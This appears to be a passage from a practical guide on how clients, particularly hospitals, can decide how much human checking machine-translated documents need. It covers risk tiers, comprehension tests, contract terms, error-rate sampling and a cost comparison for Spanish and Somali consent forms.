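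Patients at a hospital that refuses to buy cheap translations may still receive machine translations, because a nurse may make one on a phone without leaving a record. If a contractor supplies a labelled machine translation, the hospital at least has it on file, and someone can correct it later.

### Which documents need the most checking?

A client can decide how much checking each document needs by asking what the worst plausible error would do and whether the reader could ask someone before acting on the document. The examples below are ordered from least to most checking and assume a language that machines translate well.

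| Document | Worst plausible error | Can the reader ask first? | Sensible minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews for internal use | The company misjudges a product | Yes, by having the original checked | Raw machine translation |
| Standard appointment reminder | The patient misses an appointment | Yes, if the clinic has someone who speaks the language | A template that a person has checked once |
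| Discharge sheet | The patient takes the wrong dose | Often not, once at home | A qualified person compares every sentence |
| Consent form, or contract to sell a factory | The reader agrees to the wrong thing | Yes, but only before signing | Two people work from the source text |

For a language such as Somali, the client should treat each document as if it were one row lower. For documents already in the last row, the client should start from a human translation unless it has good evidence that its chosen model can handle the language.

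Haynes sketches a similar scheme, in which human interpreters handle consent, a person reviews AI translations of complex discharge instructions, and AI alone handles reminders and non-urgent messages. Sorting by document type can be misleading, because a "non-urgent" message may tell a patient to stop taking a tablet. If the translation dropped the word "stop", the message would be as dangerous as a badly translated discharge sheet.

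The scheme also doesn't treat language as a separate factor, although accuracy can vary between languages. Officials at California's health agency gave Haynes the example of a model that is 95 percent accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but might fall below 80 percent on mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog.

A client can apply the same questions to parts of a document. For a 40-page manual, the client might pay two people to check the two pages of safety warnings and one person to check the rest.

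Documents that many people will read are worth spending more on, because the cost per reader is tiny. The Chartered Institute of Linguists quotes the translation scholar Federico Federici, who argues that AI may be the only option in some emergencies but that there is no excuse for lacking professional translations of standard forms. In June 2025, a nationally approved British consent form for chemotherapy existed only in English and Welsh. A hospital knows years ahead that it will need such a form, so it has no reason to order a translation in a hurry from the cheapest bidder.

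### Can readers understand and act on it?

An accurate translation can still fail if it is too hard to read. In the research review *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) criticises evaluations that focus on text quality and neglect whether patients understand the text and act on it correctly.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford have proposed making comprehension the main standard for medical AI translation. According to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, testing would have to show that patients understand a tool's translations at least as well as those of certified human translators. The requirements would be strictest for content such as medication instructions where an error could be life-threatening. For less common languages and high-risk uses, independent bodies would test the tool before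 any hospital used it, and a public register would make it harder to hide bad results.

A hospital can run a small version of this test itself. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, suggest these steps:

1. A clinician picks five key points from the English discharge summary.
2. She turns each one into an open question, such as "Which painkillers should you avoid?"
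3. A patient representative reads only the translation and answers the questions.
4. The team compares the answers with the English.

This would reveal the missing "not" in "Do not take ibuprofen" if ibuprofen was one of the five points. A qualified interpreter should ask the questions, because a badly translated question can produce a wrong answer even when the document is clear.

A few readers are enough to find a serious problem. If a sentence would mislead half of all readers, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of five readers will misunderstand it. The chance drops to 41 percent if the sentence would mislead only one reader in ten.

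The Stanford standard can let a bad translation pass when hardly anyone understands either version, as with the myeloma booklet in London. If a larger study had found the same result, a hospital could have accepted the Google version as "no worse", despite its 11 critical errors. A hospital should therefore also set a minimum score, such as requiring that every reader know which medicines to avoid. It still needs someone to check the whole translation, since five questions can't cover every dose and warning.

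### What should the contract require?

Most cheap translation jobs probably begin with a short email and a price. A client can add a few sentences to the order, adapted by a lawyer where the stakes are high:

- AI use: "The contractor will state for each file whether it or any subcontractor used machine translation, and will name the tool and version."
- Reviewer: "A named, qualified person will compare every sentence with the source text."
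- Time: "The reviewer will spend at least two hours on every 1,000 words."
- Records: "The contractor will deliver the first draft, the final text and the editing log."
- Final version: "Nobody will change the text after the review, by hand or with software, unless the reviewer checks the change."
- Liability: "The contractor will answer for its subcontractors' errors up to an agreed sum and will hold insurance that covers machine-assisted work."

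A client can ask a contractor to label each translation using terms from ASTM, an American standards organisation. The *Section 1557 Checklist* (2025) from MasterWord, a company that sells language services, says the ASTM standard recommends the labels "bilingually reviewed translation" and "unedited machine translation". The label on a reviewed text doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft, so the client still needs the name of any tool used.

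Lopez and colleagues list what a hospital should log for each translation, including the model, the first and final versions, the translator and the editing time. Contractors can supply the same information. The researchers also suggest occasionally asking translators why they left a sentence unchanged. The answers would help separate sentences the translator approved from those they skipped, which an edit log can't do.

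Contractors won't meet these terms unless the client pays for the extra work. Two hours of review per 1,000 words, at $30 an hour, adds 6 cents a word, which is twice what some contractors charge for the finished translation. For documents that can be used as unedited AI output, the client needs only the disclosure and confidentiality terms and should pay much less.

Wang recommends that contracts define who is responsible and what happens if machine translation causes harm. That clause gives the client little protection if the contractor has no money or insurance, so a client with $100,000 at stake would do better to spend a few hundred dollars more on a second reviewer.

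### How much can a sample prove?

A client that can't read Vietnamese can pay an independent linguist to check some of the contractor's past work. Suppose she reads 300 randomly chosen sentences and finds no errors. If 1 percent of the contractor's sentences contained errors, the chance of her finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The client can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

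If *n* checked sentences contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Sentences checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Reading time at 500 words an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

The times assume 25 words per sentence. At the average Belgian rate for revision, checking 300 sentences would cost about €225, which a client that sends a contractor regular work can afford. If the linguist finds one error in the 300 sentences, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent. Hardly any client could afford the check in the last row, so almost nobody will test a contractor's promise of an error rate of one in 10,000.

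The rule assumes that the linguist notices every error. If she catches only half, finding no errors in 300 sentences shows only that the error rate is below about 2 percent. The sentences should come from many jobs, because errors cluster, and 300 sentences from one easy manual would be little guide to the accuracy of a translated contract. The contractor shouldn't know in advance which jobs the client will check. If the model or reviewer changes, the old sample becomes much less useful.

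Lopez and colleagues recommend checking a sample regularly, perhaps every month, and using software to pick texts that differ from one another. This is a good way to discover new problems, but the sample isn't random, so the rule of three doesn't strictly apply.

Sampling works much less well for a single document. If one sentence in a 100-sentence contract is wrong, a client who checks 20 sentences at random has only a 20 percent chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one error rises to 68 percent if five sentences are wrong, and to about 90 percent if ten are. Checking a sample can therefore reveal a careless translation and, over many jobs, show that a contractor is reliable, but it can't show that a particular contract is accurate.

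A client that can't afford to have a linguist check a whole document should choose the sentences where an error is most likely to cause a large loss. In a discharge sheet, the linguist could check every sentence that contains a dose, a "not" or a reason to call the doctor. In a contract, she could check everything on payment, liability and termination. She may miss an error elsewhere, such as in a definition.

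### A consent form in Spanish and Somali

Suppose a hospital needs a standard 1,000-word surgical consent form translated into Spanish and Somali. It can have a qualified reviewer correct a machine draft, or it can order a professional translation and have a second person revise it.

The table uses the bottom of Haynes's price range for Spanish and the top for Somali, and assumes that reviewers earn $50 an hour. Working times are based on the speeds in Brewster's study, but the Somali times use the slower Armenian speed because the study's Somali linguists may have stopped too early. The number of errors is based on the rates that Martos and colleagues found in Seattle, applied to a form with 18 sections. The table also assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors.

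| Language and method | Cost | Working time | Average number of sections with a clinically impactful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, raw machine output | Under $1 | Minutes | 1.2 |
| Spanish, corrected machine draft | $100 | 2 hours | 0.6 |
| Spanish, professional translation and revision | $200 | 6 hours | 0.6 |
| Somali, raw machine output | Under $1 | Minutes | 17 |
| Somali, corrected machine draft | $125 | 2.5 hours | 8 |
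| Somali, professional translation and revision | $425 | 7 hours | 1.2 |

In Spanish, the corrected machine draft is the better choice because it leaves about as many errors as the professional route for half the price. The hospital can spend the $100 it saves on a second reviewer, who would reduce the average number of errors left to about 0.4 if the two reviewers' misses overlapped as much as in the planted-error experiment. With an in-house reviewer, the form could be ready the same day.

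For the Somali form, the hospital should pay for the professional translation and revision. The extra $300 removes about seven faulty sections and comes to $3 per patient if 100 Somali-speaking patients eventually sign the form. A standard form isn't urgent, so the hospital can wait the week or more that the work might take.

The figure of 8 for the corrected Somali draft is probably too high for a current LLM. It is based on Azure's raw translations, whereas GPT-4o's Somali drafts carried about the same clinical risk as professional translations once Brewster's linguists had corrected them. If the hospital tests a newer model and its Somali drafts are good, the cheaper method may be enough. Until then, it is worth paying $300 to avoid the risk.

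Even the professionally translated Somali form would often contain an error. With an average of 1.2 faulty sections per form, about 70 percent of forms would have at least one if errors fell at random. The percentage would be lower if errors clustered, and many errors might only delay care, but the hospital should still test the form with a few Somali readers before using it.

A patient whose operation is tomorrow can't wait for any of this and will need a qualified interpreter. The hospital should provide one even when a translated form exists. Interpreters who go through the same form many times will notice which lines confuse patients, so the hospital should ask them to report those lines and should then correct the form.
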